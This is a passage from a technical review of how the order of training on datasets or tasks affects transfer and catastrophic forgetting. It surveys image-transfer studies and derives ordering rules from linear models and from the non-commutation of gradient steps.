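Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues (2021), in *Factors of Influence for Transfer Learning across Diverse Appearance Domains*, studied the question on a much larger scale, with a design close to ordinary sequential fine-tuning. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on a source dataset until convergence, gave it a new head, and fine-tuned it again on a target dataset, updating the whole network both times. The baseline was the same pretrained network fine-tuned directly on the target. They ran more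 than 2,000 experiments on 20 datasets, including consumer photos, driving scenes, and aerial and underwater images, and used each dataset as both source and target. The tasks were to label every pixel, find objects, locate body joints or estimate depth. They reported gains as a percentage of the baseline score and counted a gain of more than 2% as positive.

Training on an intermediate dataset first often lowered the score on the target. With small target sets, usually of 150 images, it raised the score in 21% of 509 experiments and lowered it by more than 2% in 56%. When the intermediate and target datasets shared both a task type and a kind of image, it raised the score in 69% of experiments and lowered it in 17%.

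Within that favourable group, source size seemed to matter a lot. Transfer was positive in 60% of the experiments where the source was larger than the target, and in 5% of those where it was smaller. Mensink and colleagues then cut every source to at most 1,500 images and repeated the pixel-labelling experiments. Most of the pattern remained. COCO, a varied collection of consumer photos, was still a good source for other consumer photos and for indoor scenes. Mapillary, which has street scenes from around the world, was still a good source for most other driving datasets, while driving datasets from a single country or region were generally worse sources.

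They concluded that a source should include the target's image domain. Datasets of consumer photos, which contain streets and rooms, helped with driving and indoor targets, but no driving or indoor dataset helped with a consumer target. To measure inclusion, they averaged the distance from each target image to its closest source image, using a trained network's features. This average is small when the source covers the target, even if the source also contains much else. With source sizes capped, its rank correlation with transfer gains was 0.42. The reverse measure, from each source image to the closest target image, had a correlation of only 0.06. Source images that are irrelevant to the target therefore seem to do little harm.

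This is the best evidence for the richer-source explanation, because it comes from pretrained networks, full fine-tuning and many datasets. But it is a correlation across datasets that differ in many ways, and a correlation of 0.42 leaves most of the ranking unexplained.

In *On dataset transferability in medical image classification*, Juodelyte, Ferrante and colleagues (2024) also found no relationship between a source dataset's size and how well it transferred. They took networks pretrained on 15 source datasets and fine-tuned them on 11 medical targets. Some medical datasets, or combinations of them, were better sources than ImageNet, which is far larger and more varied but contains few images like the targets.

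### Is it just target difficulty?

Models score high on an easy target dataset after fine-tuning on almost any source dataset. Comparing raw scores in the two directions can therefore make a source look good only because its target is easy.

The problem affects *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (Hossain, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). The study used five chest X-ray datasets from different hospitals and populations, which make 20 ordered pairs of source and target. An ImageNet-pretrained network trained on labelled source images and unlabelled target images at the same time, so this was not sequential fine-tuning. A second objective pushed the network towards features that don't indicate which hospital an image came from. The study scored each network on the target by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random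 pneumonia image above a random healthy one.

Before this training, Hossain and colleagues passed each dataset through a separate frozen network and measured how cleanly its healthy and pneumonia images separated. In all ten pairs, AUC was higher when the source was the dataset with more class overlap and the target was the one with more separable classes. Without the adaptation objective, this held in eight of ten. Datasets with more overlap were also better sources on average, with a correlation of −0.92 between separability and mean AUC as a source. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a network can fit a cleanly separated dataset with a few narrow features, while overlapping classes force it to learn broader ones. This is a version of the richer-source explanation, and they present it as an observation that needs more datasets.

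Target difficulty could produce most of this result. Mean AUC ranged from 0.762 to 0.968 across targets, a spread of 0.207, but the spread across sources was only 0.077. Each source's mean leaves out the source itself, so the hardest dataset's mean covers four easier targets and the easiest dataset's mean covers four harder ones. If scores depended only on the target, the source means would still spread by a quarter of 0.207, or about 0.05, and the hardest target would look like the best source. The separability rule would also still predict nine of the ten directions correctly, because ranking the datasets by separability and by mean AUC as a target gives the same order except for one neighbouring pair.

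The study also ran each pair with a single random seed and used each network's best score on the target test images during training. Its direction rule may help predict which direction will score higher. But the study compares scores on two different test sets without subtracting the score a network trained on the target would achieve, so it doesn't establish transfer asymmetry.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion about which dataset is better to train on first. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in both orders, measuring how well they resist small image changes chosen to fool them. With three architectures, networks trained on CIFAR-10 and then MNIST ended up more robust than those trained in the opposite order. But compared with training on the final dataset alone, pretraining on CIFAR-10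 made LeNet, a small early image network, less robust on MNIST, while pretraining on MNIST made it more robust on CIFAR-10. By that comparison the simpler dataset was the more helpful source, though only LeNet showed a clear reversal, and these results concern robustness rather than accuracy.

Dataset difficulty is less of a problem for the letters experiment and for Mensink and colleagues, because both measured gains over baselines on the same target. Mensink and colleagues also computed their correlation with inclusion across many targets, so one unusually easy dataset couldn't have produced it.

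### Does it survive full fine-tuning?

Unlike freezing layers, full fine-tuning lets a network learn on the target any features that the source didn't supply. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on networks pretrained on ImageNet:

| Target dataset | Test error, frozen features (%) | Test error, full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (common objects) | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 24.2 | 14.0 |
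| CUB-200 (bird species) | 35.1 | 21.0 |

Full fine-tuning gained under two points on common objects, which resemble the images in ImageNet, but 10 and 14 points on cars and birds, where the classes differ in fine details. These runs test transfer in only one direction, but they suggest that frozen features exaggerate the disadvantage of a source that lacks what is needed for the target. If so, they would also exaggerate transfer asymmetry.

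Results on the synthetic datasets of Gerace and colleagues are consistent with this. With 200 target examples, fine-tuning the transferred layer hurt accuracy on simple targets, where the frozen features were already suitable, and slightly helped on complex ones, so the gap narrowed. *Optimal transfer protocol by incremental layer defrosting* (2023) reports that the best number of layers to freeze depends on the size of the target set and its similarity to the source. Freezing the same layers in both directions may therefore suit one direction better than the other.

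Mensink and colleagues fine-tuned every layer and still found some asymmetry, though it shrank as the target set grew. When the source and target shared a domain and task type, 69% of experiments with small target sets had positive gains, and 44% had gains above 10%. With the full target sets, these figures fell to 33% and 9%. For a developer with plenty of data for the second task, the choice of source matters much less than the frozen-feature experiments suggest.

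### Transfer is only part of the order effect

Most of these studies measure transfer but not forgetting, so they cover only one of the two parts of the order effect. Mensink and colleagues say forgetting is irrelevant to their question because they care only about the target dataset.

| Study | Starts from a pretrained network | Trains the backbone on the second dataset | Measures gain over training on the target alone | Measures forgetting |
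|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fayek and colleagues | No | Partly, depending on the number of frozen blocks | Yes | No |
| Gerace and colleagues | No | Only in side comparisons | Yes | No |
| Mensink and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hossain and colleagues | Yes | Yes, together with the source data | No | No |
| Alyamac and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The exception is *Evaluating the Impact of Task Granularity on Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Alyamac, Janmeda and colleagues, 2026). Alyamac and colleagues made two tasks from ten CIFAR-100 classes, five kinds of vehicle and five kinds of reptile. The coarse task is to tell vehicles from reptiles, and the fine task is to name the exact class. Each task had its own head and its own 2,500 training images. They trained ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image network) and a small network with one hidden layer for 50 epochs on one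 task and then 50 on the other, in both orders.

| Network | Change in coarse accuracy after fine training (points) | Change in fine accuracy after coarse training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | +2.5 | −6.6 |
| Small network | −14.9 | −2.5 |

In ResNet-18, training on the fine task after the coarse one caused no forgetting of the coarse task, but the reverse order caused forgetting of the fine task. In the small network, the coarse task was forgotten far more. Alyamac and colleagues suggest that a deep network can hold coarse and fine features in different layers, while a small one has to reorganise its few features to solve the harder task.

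The evidence is thin. Every result comes from one random seed, so chance could account for the smaller changes (2.5 points is 25 of the 1,000 test images). Neither network was pretrained. The second task's head started from averages of the trained fine head's weights when that task was the coarse one, but from random weights when it was the fine one. The forgetting figures also come from different tests, one with two possible answers and one with ten, so they aren't directly comparable. Alyamac and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which the order that causes less forgetting of the first task leads to worse learning of the second. But accuracy on the second task is naturally lower when that task has ten classes instead of two.

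The ResNet-18 result makes it harder to use the richer-source explanation to choose an order. The fine task contains the coarse one, because any image that shows a lizard also shows a reptile. Training on the fine task second therefore keeps rehearsing the coarse distinction, while training on the coarse task second does not require the network to tell lizards from snakes. If this reasoning is right, the broad dataset should go first to improve transfer but last to reduce forgetting. The small network's result contradicts the claim about forgetting, so that claim remains a conjecture.

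The direction with larger transfer isn't necessarily the better training order, even ignoring forgetting. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) compares schedules that train on a task's levels from easy to hard with the same schedules reversed. Transfer from hard levels to easy ones was often larger than transfer from easy to hard, especially when the target was easy. The hard-first schedule still did worse overall because it reached the easy levels late, when there was little accuracy left to gain on them. Its gains there were smaller than the easy-first schedule's gains on the hard levels.

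## Linear models trained to convergence and the ordering rules they predict

Experiments on image datasets mix transfer, forgetting, dataset size and difficulty, so it is hard to tell which makes one order better. For a linear model trained to convergence, a short formula gives the exact forgetting and shows what determines the better order of two tasks. Longer sequences need more theory, and the rules that work for them can be wrong for a pair.

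### A formula for two tasks

We use the two-weight model from the first section, with unit-length inputs a and b, but training can start from any weights. The starting model's shortfalls on A and B are r_A and r_B. The angle between the inputs is θ, so their overlap a·b is cos θ.

Training on A adds r_A times a to the weights. This solves A and also raises the prediction for B by cos θ r_A, so the shortfall on B becomes r_B − cos θ r_A. Training on B then adds that much of b to the weights, which shifts the prediction for A by cos θ times the same amount. The error on A was zero before the shift, so

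forgetting of A under A→B = cos²θ (r_B − cos θ r_A)²

and, swapping the letters,

forgetting of B under B→A = cos²θ (r_A − cos θ r_B)².

From zero weights, the shortfalls are 1 and 2, and the formulas give the 0.5625 and 0 found earlier. If training starts from (0, 2.309) instead, the weights already solve B, because 0.866 × 2.309 = 2, but they still predict 0 for A.

| Starting weights | r_A | r_B | Forgetting of A under A→B | Forgetting of B under B→A |
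|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.5625 | 0 |
| (0, 2.309) | 1 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

A→B is now the better order, although the tasks are the same. Under B→A, training on B changes nothing, and training on A then raises the prediction for B from 2 to 2.5. Under A→B, training on A raises the prediction for B to 2.5, and training on B then returns it to 2 but lowers the prediction for A from 1 to 0.75.

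Subtracting the second formula from the first gives

forgetting under A→B − forgetting under B→A = sin²θ cos²θ (r_B² − r_A²).

The angle affects only the size of this difference, and the starting shortfalls determine its sign. The better order starts with the task that the starting model gets more wrong. If the starting model is equally wrong on both tasks, both orders cause equal forgetting, whatever the overlap. The second task always ends with zero error, so the same expression also gives the difference in total final error between the A→B and B→A models.

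These results are derived in a toy model with one example per task, inputs of equal length and no backbone whose features could change. They still give a reason to expect that the better order of two datasets can differ between pretrained models, because earlier training determines what a model still gets wrong on each dataset.

### Training as repeated projection

The same geometry applies to tasks with many examples. Evron and colleagues assume that some set of weights w* solves every task perfectly. The weights that solve any one task then form a flat surface through w*, which in the two-weight model is a line. As before, training to convergence moves the weights to the nearest solution, a step called an orthogonal projection. Training on a sequence of tasks therefore applies a sequence of projections, none of which can move the weights further from w*.

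In the two-weight model this gives another way to see the result above. If the weights are at distance D from the joint solution w* after the first task, training on the second causes forgetting of D² sin²θ cos²θ. The first move is as long as the starting shortfall on the first task, and by Pythagoras' theorem a longer move leaves a smaller D. So training first on the task with the larger shortfall causes less forgetting.

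The factor sin²θ cos²θ is zero at 0 and 90 degrees and largest at 45 degrees, so two tasks interfere least when their inputs are nearly identical or nearly unrelated. Evron and colleagues prove a general version using principal angles, which compare the directions spanned by the two tasks' inputs. After one pass through two tasks, the model forgets nothing, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees. This condition doesn't depend on which task comes first, so when it holds, order can't matter on the training data.

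As training alternates between A and B for more cycles, the angle that causes the most forgetting shrinks towards zero. When the tasks are nearly parallel, training on each one moves the weights only a short distance, so they approach w* slowly. Similar tasks therefore cause little forgetting after one pass but can cause the most after many cycles.

Forgetting can approach its largest possible value as the number of tasks grows. Evron and colleagues show this with a sequence in which each task is very similar to the one before it, so each training stage moves the weights only a short distance and they stay far from w*. Most of the tasks are close to the first, and the last is almost at right angles to them. A random order avoids this. If each of k training stages uses a task drawn at random, the expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r̄)/k, where d is the number of weights and r̄ is the average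 number of independent examples per task. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) gives a newer bound for random orders that also shrinks about as 1/k.

Input scale also affects which order is better, though not when all inputs have equal length. Doubling both the input and the target of task A doesn't change the weights that solve A, so both orders end at the same weights as before. But the squared error on A is now four times as large, which makes A→B worse and doesn't affect B→A. In this model, the task with larger inputs should go last.

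Ding, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Forgetting in Continual Learning with Linear Regression*, reach the opposite conclusion for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small samples of data. With enough data, forgetting tends to increase when tasks with larger covariance eigenvalues come later. These eigenvalues measure how much a task's inputs vary along their main directions. The results probably differ because of the amount of training. Gradient steps are larger along directions where inputs vary more, so a limited number of steps on such a task moves the weights further, while training to convergence removes this difference. Ding and colleagues also find that a suitable step size reduces forgetting, and their simulations with linear models and deep networks support the analysis.

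### Outlier tasks and alternating tasks

A single set of weights may not solve every task. Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, give each task its own true weights w₁*, w₂* and so on, with random inputs and noisy targets. The error on a task is the squared distance between the model's weights and that task's true weights. The model has p weights and sees n examples per task, with n smaller than p. Writing s = 1 − n/p for the share of spare weights, the expected forgetting after two tasks is

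−s(1 − s) ‖w₁*‖² + (1 − s) ‖w₁* − w₂*‖² + a noise term.

The noise term and the gap between the two tasks are the same in both orders, so only the first term depends on the order. It makes forgetting smaller when the task with larger true weights comes first. Training starts from zero, so ‖w₁*‖² is also the starting model's error on the first task. As in the two-weight model, there is less forgetting when the task with the larger starting error comes first.

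However, Lin and colleagues also derive the expected final error averaged over both tasks, and it is the same in both orders. The order with less forgetting begins with a task that n examples can't fully teach, so the error on that task is already higher before training on the second begins. Whenever the first task is only partly learned, the two orders can differ in forgetting without differing in average final error.

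With T tasks, the squared gap between the true weights of tasks i and j enters the forgetting formula with the weight

(1 − s)(s^(T−i) − s^(j−i) + s^(T−j)), for i < j.

This weight is smallest for neighbouring tasks near the start, so forgetting is lowest when the most dissimilar pairs are there. With four tasks, the weight on the first pair is negative when s is below about 0.62, and making those two tasks less alike then reduces forgetting. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on four tasks made from handwritten digits, where forgetting increased as the first two tasks shared more classes.

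In linear models trained to convergence, a single outlier among otherwise identical tasks is best placed between second and halfway through the sequence, and its best position moves earlier as the model gains spare weights. When there are equal numbers of two kinds of task, the best order for four or six tasks alternates between the kinds. The digit experiments matched these predictions, with the outlier best placed in the first half in all three cases tested and an alternating order best for four tasks. The experimental results are averages over only three random seeds.

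The order that minimizes final average error can differ from the one that minimizes forgetting. If all the true weights have equal length, the best order for final average error runs from the task most dissimilar to the others overall to the least dissimilar, which puts the outlier first. Final average error is the better criterion for a developer who cares about the finished model, because forgetting doesn't measure how well each task was learned in the first place.

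### The longest path through the tasks

Bell and Lawrence looked for ordering rules in real networks a year earlier. They treated tasks as points with a distance between each pair, so an order is a path that visits every point once. They expected the shortest path, which moves between similar tasks, to cause the least forgetting, and also tested the longest path.

The first test used the artificial striped images described earlier, for which the true distances between tasks are known. Over 20 sets of tasks, average forgetting was 0.056 lower on the longest path than on the shortest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither path differed reliably from a random order.

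Real datasets don't come with known distances, so Bell and Lawrence built one from the curvature of the loss. They trained a separate network on each task, all from the same starting weights. At the weights of the network trained on task j, they computed the Hessian H_j of the loss on j, and the gradient g_k of the loss on another task k. The distance is

c(j, k) = g_kᵀ H_j g_k.

Training on j has finished, so the gradient of the loss on j is close to zero at these weights. A small step of size η on task k therefore raises the loss on j by about ½η² c(j, k). A large value means that the loss on j curves upward sharply in the direction of that step. The distance c(j, k) can differ from c(k, j), and computing it takes little work because it needs only the Hessian's product with one vector.

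In the two-weight model, c(A, B) is exactly eight times the forgetting of A under A→B. From zero weights it is 4.5 for A→B and 0 for B→A, so the order with the shorter path is better. The original expectation was sensible for a pair of tasks.

On longer sequences it failed. The sequences had five two-class tasks for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, and ten for CIFAR-100. The changes in average forgetting were:

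| Dataset | Longest path minus shortest | Longest path minus random order |
|---|---|---|
| Striped images | −0.065 | −0.021 |
| MNIST | −0.098 | −0.053 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.105 | −0.043 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.035 | −0.026 |

Training along the longest path caused reliably less forgetting than training along the shortest on all four datasets, but reliably less than training in a random order only on MNIST. The paper's text gives 0.011 for CIFAR-10 in the first column, but the table's 0.105 is probably right because it agrees with the differences from a random order. The gap was smaller with ten tasks than with five, although the five-task and ten-task sequences also came from different datasets.

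Bell and Lawrence suggest that a long path keeps the tasks' representations apart. Another possible explanation, based on the projection picture, is that a big move causes a lot of forgetting on the task just learned but also brings the weights closer to a joint solution, so later moves are smaller. Adding up the forgetting between neighbouring tasks leaves out this effect, because most of the forgetting in a long sequence depends on where the weights end up.

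The result doesn't carry over to two tasks. For A and B in the two-weight model, the longest-path rule gives the order A→B, which causes more forgetting than B→A.

### Why order matters with three or more tasks

Li and Hiratani explain the longest-path result with a linear model of many tasks. In their model, a set of hidden factors s, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, generates both the inputs and the targets of task μ:

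x = A_μ s, y* = B_μ s.

The matrices A_μ and B_μ are random but correlated across tasks. A table C_in gives the correlation between each pair of tasks' input matrices, and C_out does the same for the targets. Two tasks' inputs occupy the same directions when their input correlation is 1 and are unrelated when it is 0. A linear network y = Wx starts from zero weights and trains to convergence on each task in turn.

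When the inputs have many more dimensions than there are hidden factors, the total final error, averaged over random tasks, is

‖ C_out^(1/2) (I − (I + U)⁻¹ C_in) ‖²_F.

Here I is the identity matrix, ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries, and U is the part of C_in above its diagonal. The rows and columns follow the training order, so each entry of U is the similarity between a task and a later one. Changing the order rearranges the rows and columns of C_in, which moves similarities into and out of U. The expression's value can change with the order because it uses U separately instead of using all of C_in evenly.

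The formula is easier to follow when all tasks share the same targets, so that every entry of C_out is 1. It then reduces to the calculation for the two-weight model, extended to more weights and tasks, with inputs of length one, overlaps taken from C_in and every target equal to 1. Let v_t be the shortfall on task t when its training begins. Each earlier task has already supplied part of the answer:

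v_t = 1 − Σ_{i<t} C_in(i, t) v_i.

Each later task then shifts the prediction for task i by its overlap with i times its own shortfall, so at the end

error on task i = (Σ_{j>i} C_in(i, j) v_j)².

Only later tasks can damage task i, which is why the upper triangle matters.

For two tasks with input similarity ρ, the total error is ρ²(1 − ρ)² in either order. It is largest at ρ = 0.5, so intermediate similarity is again the worst case. The two orders also give equal errors for other values of C_out. This agrees with the two-task formula, in which order has no effect if the starting model is equally wrong on both tasks. The theory therefore predicts no order effect for a pair on average over random tasks, though a particular pair can still have one.

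The order starts to matter with three tasks. Suppose that A, B and C form a chain, with similarity 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between A and C. The formula gives a total error of 0.20 for A→B→C and for B→A→C, but 0.07 for A→C→B, which trains on the two ends first and the middle last.

### The two rules

To get general ordering rules, Li and Hiratani start from tasks that are all equally similar, with similarity m, and change each pair's similarity slightly. The resulting change in final error is a sum over pairs, in which each pair's change in similarity is multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the two tasks' positions in the sequence. With seven tasks and m = 0.3, making the first two tasks more alike raises the error, while making the first and last more alike lowers it. The coefficient is the sum of two parts, and each part gives an ordering rule.

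The first part gets smaller as either task in the pair moves later, so similar pairs belong late in the sequence and dissimilar pairs early. A simple way to do this is to train on the least typical task first and the most typical one last, where a task's typicality is its total similarity to the others. In simulations with random similarities, this order beat both a random order and its own reverse when the tasks were fairly similar on average, but not when the average similarity was small.

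The second part depends only on how far apart the two tasks are in the sequence. If there are enough tasks, it favours placing similar tasks far apart and dissimilar tasks next to each other, so the longest path through the tasks should beat the shortest, as Bell and Lawrence found. At m = 0.3, the formula for this part clearly supports the rule with seven tasks, but its coefficient is almost zero with three.

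A chain of five tasks, A to E, illustrates both rules. Li and Hiratani set the similarity between neighbours to a, between tasks two steps apart to a², and so on. They compared all 120 orders and found that the best and worst differed about sevenfold. The order A, B, C, D, E was among the worst at every value of a, while two orders that began with A and ended with B did consistently well. The table covers these orders for a = 0.5.

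| Order | Shortfall when training on each task begins | Total final error |
|---|---|---|
| A→B→C→D→E | 1, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.61 |
| A→C→E→D→B | 1, 0.75, 0.75, 0.13, 0 | 0.13 |
| A→E→C→D→B | 1, 0.94, 0.52, 0.15, 0.09 | 0.12 |

In the first row, every task after A still requires a sizeable change, and each change disturbs everything learned before it. In the other two rows, the large changes come early. By the time training reaches D and B, the model already nearly solves them, so training on them disturbs earlier learning very little. The error in the first row is about five times that in the third.

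A good task order can perform poorly at first. For tasks arranged in a tree, the best order started with the leaves and moved inwards. In simulation, its average error was higher than a random order's until about the fourth task, and lower after that. Someone who picked each next task to minimise the error so far would have rejected this order.

### Tests on image datasets

To use these rules on real images, Li and Hiratani needed an estimate of similarity. They trained one network on each task alone and tested it on the other tasks. For tasks A and B,

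ρ_AB = 1 − ½ ( √(ε_B[W_A] / ε_B,chance) + √(ε_A[W_B] / ε_A,chance) ),

where ε_B[W_A] is the error on B of the network trained on A, and ε_B,chance is that network's error when B's labels are shuffled. A network trained on A that does no better than chance on B contributes nothing to the similarity. The estimate requires one trained network per task, compared with 120 sequences to try every order of five tasks.

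The experiments used five two-class tasks from each of three datasets, with a fully connected network with two hidden layers for Fashion-MNIST and a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On all three datasets, training on the least typical task first beat the reverse order and the average random order, and the longest path beat the shortest path and random orders. The typicality rule was slightly better on average than the longest-path rule. On CIFAR-100, the typicality rule's advantage over the reverse order grew as the number of tasks increased from three to seven, as the linear model predicts, but the longest path's advantage over the shortest did not.

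Results from three datasets and two kinds of network agree with the linear formula, which is good evidence that the rules aren't specific to linear models. They are weaker evidence about fine-tuning a pretrained model on different image datasets, because the networks were small and not pretrained. The tasks in each sequence were also pairs of classes from one dataset, so they were alike in size and image type, and roughly alike in difficulty.

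The similarity measure also averages the two directions, which hides transfer asymmetry just as averaging the zero-shot changes does. Keeping the directions separate wouldn't have helped, because the theory represents similarity as a symmetric table. The rules can therefore place a task in a sequence relative to several others, but they can't choose between A→B and B→A.

The theory also assumes that training starts from zero weights. For a linear model, starting from other weights is equivalent to starting from zero after subtracting the model's initial predictions from each task's targets. A pretrained model may have nearly solved one task and be far from solving another. The tasks' initial errors are then no longer equal, and the two-task formula shows that this difference alone can determine which order is better.

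### Choosing the next task by its error

A rule that uses the current model's errors doesn't need this assumption. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) studies two such rules, both borrowed from methods for solving systems of linear equations. One picks the task whose solutions lie furthest from the current weights. The other, called maximum residual, picks the task on which the current model's error is largest, which can be estimated by testing the model on a small sample of each task.

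For two tasks with inputs of length one, the maximum-residual rule always chooses the order with less forgetting, because it starts with the task that the model gets more wrong. In the five-task chain above, starting from A, the rule selects E, C, D and then B, which is the best order in the table. It can't determine the first task because every task starts with a shortfall of 1, but the typicality rule can.

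Tsipory and colleagues first found that average loss fell faster with the greedy rules than with random order on 50 synthetic regression tasks. They then split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 50 two-class tasks and trained one shared linear head on the features of a frozen 20-layer network, with a penalty for moving the head's weights away from their previous values. Both greedy rules beat random order in average test accuracy, and using only 1% of the data (five images per class) to choose tasks worked as well as using all of it.

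Among these linear-model studies, this experiment comes closest to fine-tuning a pretrained network, but it trains only the head and keeps the backbone frozen. In the main version, the backbone had been pretrained on all 100 classes from which the tasks were drawn. Tsipory and colleagues also ran versions with features learned from CIFAR-10, and with separate images for pretraining and for training the head.

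If the tasks share a joint solution and each leaves only one direction in the weights undetermined, a greedy order of T tasks ends with an average loss of at most 1/(eT), where 1 is the largest possible loss. For more general tasks, a greedy order that uses each task once can fail. Tsipory and colleagues construct collections for which its final loss stays near 1/8 however many tasks there are, while the expected loss under a random order falls to zero as tasks are added. The greedy order uses up the dissimilar tasks early, and training on the similar ones left over moves the model away from what it learned. Allowing tasks to repeat prevents this failure. So does switching to a random order once the weight changes become small, although this mixed rule did worse than a purely greedy one in their experiments.

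These results concern the loss at the end of the sequence. If the model must make predictions on each new task before training on it, placing similar tasks next to each other can work better, because each one prepares the model for the next. Tsipory and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies found that similar neighbours worked best. Those studies trained a separate model for each task, so nothing could be forgotten and only transfer mattered.

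### When training stops early

Both of Li and Hiratani's rules assume that the model is trained to convergence on each task. *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) studies a single pass through each task's data, and its experiments favour the opposite of the neighbour rule.

They trained small fully connected networks on six tasks in a row, two similar and four dissimilar, and moved the second similar task progressively further from the first in the sequence. In one version, the two similar tasks used the same classes but different images, with 2,000 images per task. The table gives the results on CIFAR-100 and on permuted MNIST, where each task scrambles the pixels of handwritten digits in its own fixed way. Both columns for each dataset are averages over five seeds.

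| Distance between the similar tasks | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 backward transfer (points) | Permuted MNIST accuracy (%) | Permuted MNIST backward transfer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | 23.6 | +2.0 | 75.4 | +5.9 |
| 3 | 23.2 | +1.8 | 74.2 | +5.8 |
| 5 | 21.7 | −0.5 | 73.6 | +5.3 |

Putting the similar tasks next to each other gave the best result on both datasets, though the differences are under three points and the table doesn't show the spread across seeds. The networks had barely begun to learn, since 2,000 images in batches of 128 amount to about 16 gradient steps per task. Backward transfer was mostly positive, so later training was still improving earlier tasks on average. At this stage, a second similar task acts mainly as more training on the first, so it is unsurprising that it helps most when it comes immediately after.

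The accompanying theory doesn't settle when the neighbour rule should reverse. Cao and colleagues derive upper limits on forgetting that contain a factor q = 4(1 − γμ)ⁿ, where γ is the step size, μ is the least curvature of the loss and n is the number of examples per task. The limit is lowest with similar tasks spread apart when q is below 1, which happens if each task has enough examples, and with similar tasks side by side when q is above 1. But the 4 comes from inequalities used in the proof, not from the training itself. The order that minimises the upper limit also may not minimise forgetting itself. The experiments are better evidence that the rule depends on how long each task trains, but they used networks much smaller than the pretrained models that developers fine-tune.

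## Small gradient steps that do not commute, and tests of that account

The ordering rules for linear models assume that training solves each task completely. Fine-tuning often stops earlier, and the output of a deep network is not linear in its weights. Another account assumes a single small gradient step on each task. It applies to almost any smooth loss and gives an explicit formula for the difference between the A→B and B→A models.

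### One step on each task

Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the task A and task B losses at the starting weights θ₀. A gradient step of size η on task A moves the weights by −η g_A. If the second step also used the gradient at θ₀, both orders would end at θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B).

In the order A→B, however, the gradient on B comes from weights that the step on A has already moved. The Hessian H_B, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on B, gives the change in that gradient as the weights move. For a small step,

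gradient on B after the step on A ≈ g_B − η H_B g_A.

Stepping against this gradient leads to

θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

and, swapping the letters,

θ_BA ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_A g_B.

The first-order parts are the same, so subtracting leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

The vector in parentheses is the Lie bracket of the two tasks' gradient steps. Two operations commute if their order makes no difference, and the bracket measures how far these two steps are from commuting. The error in the approximation is proportional to η³, so it shrinks faster than the bracket term as the steps get smaller.

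The two-weight example illustrates the formula. Its inputs are a = (1, 0) and b = (0.5, 0.866), its targets are 1 and 2, and its weights start at zero. With half the squared error as the loss and η = 0.1, each step moves the weights along the task's input by a tenth of the difference between the target and the prediction.

| Order | After the first step | Shortfall on the second task | After both steps |
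|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | (0.1, 0) | 1.95 | (0.1975, 0.1689) |
| B→A | (0.1, 0.1732) | 0.9 | (0.1900, 0.1732) |

The end points differ by (0.0075, −0.0043). The formula gives the same result. Each gradient is minus the shortfall times the input, so g_A = (−1, 0) and g_B = (−1, −1.732). Multiplying a vector by H_B gives b scaled by the vector's dot product with b, so H_B g_A = −0.5 b = (−0.25, −0.433). In the same way, H_A g_B = (−1, 0). The bracket H_B g_A − H_A g_B is therefore (0.75, −0.433), and multiplying it by 0.01 gives the measured difference. The match is exact because the Hessian of a squared error in a linear model is constant, which leaves no η³ remainder.

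The formula is only approximate in real networks. Kwapong trained small image networks with one gradient step on each task, in both orders, and compared the distance between the two end points with the formula's prediction. The measured and predicted distances agreed to within 1% for step sizes up to 0.01. At a step size of 0.1, the measured distance in a network for clothing images was 12% shorter than predicted.

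### From a difference in weights to a better order

The bracket describes how the two models differ, but choosing an order requires knowing which is better at some target task E. A small movement of the weights changes the loss on E by about its dot product with the gradient g_E. Applying this to the difference between the two models gives

L_E(θ_AB) − L_E(θ_BA) ≈ η² g_E · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

If the right-hand side is negative, A→B should give the lower loss on E. In *Commute Your Domains* (2025), Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya used this projection to check whether a training schedule is locally optimal, meaning that no small change in the order of its data would improve it. This lets them check an existing schedule, but it doesn't give a way to construct one.

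With task A as the target in the two-weight example, the dot product is −0.75, so the formula predicts that the loss on A will be 0.0075 lower after A→B than after B→A. The actual losses are 0.3220 for A→B and 0.3281 for B→A, a gap of 0.0060. Sweeney gets closer by taking the target's gradient at θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B), a point near both end points that can be computed without running either order. This predicts a gap of 0.0060 in the example. With task B as the target, the dot product is zero, so the formula predicts no gap, and the two models have equal losses on B.

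After one step on each task, A→B is the better order, as predicted. When training ran to convergence, B→A was better, with no error on either task.

### The conjectured link to forgetting

The bracket entered continual learning through a theoretical paper, Dherin's (2023) *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis*. Dherin looked for a smooth path through weight space that passes through the point reached by two successive gradient steps on different losses. To a first approximation, this path descends the sum of the two losses plus a small penalty on steep gradients. The penalty favours flat regions, where networks tend to generalise better. When the bracket is not zero, a further term proportional to it makes the path deviate from this descent. No other term of the same size can do this, so Dherin conjectured that the bracket may be linked to catastrophic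 forgetting.

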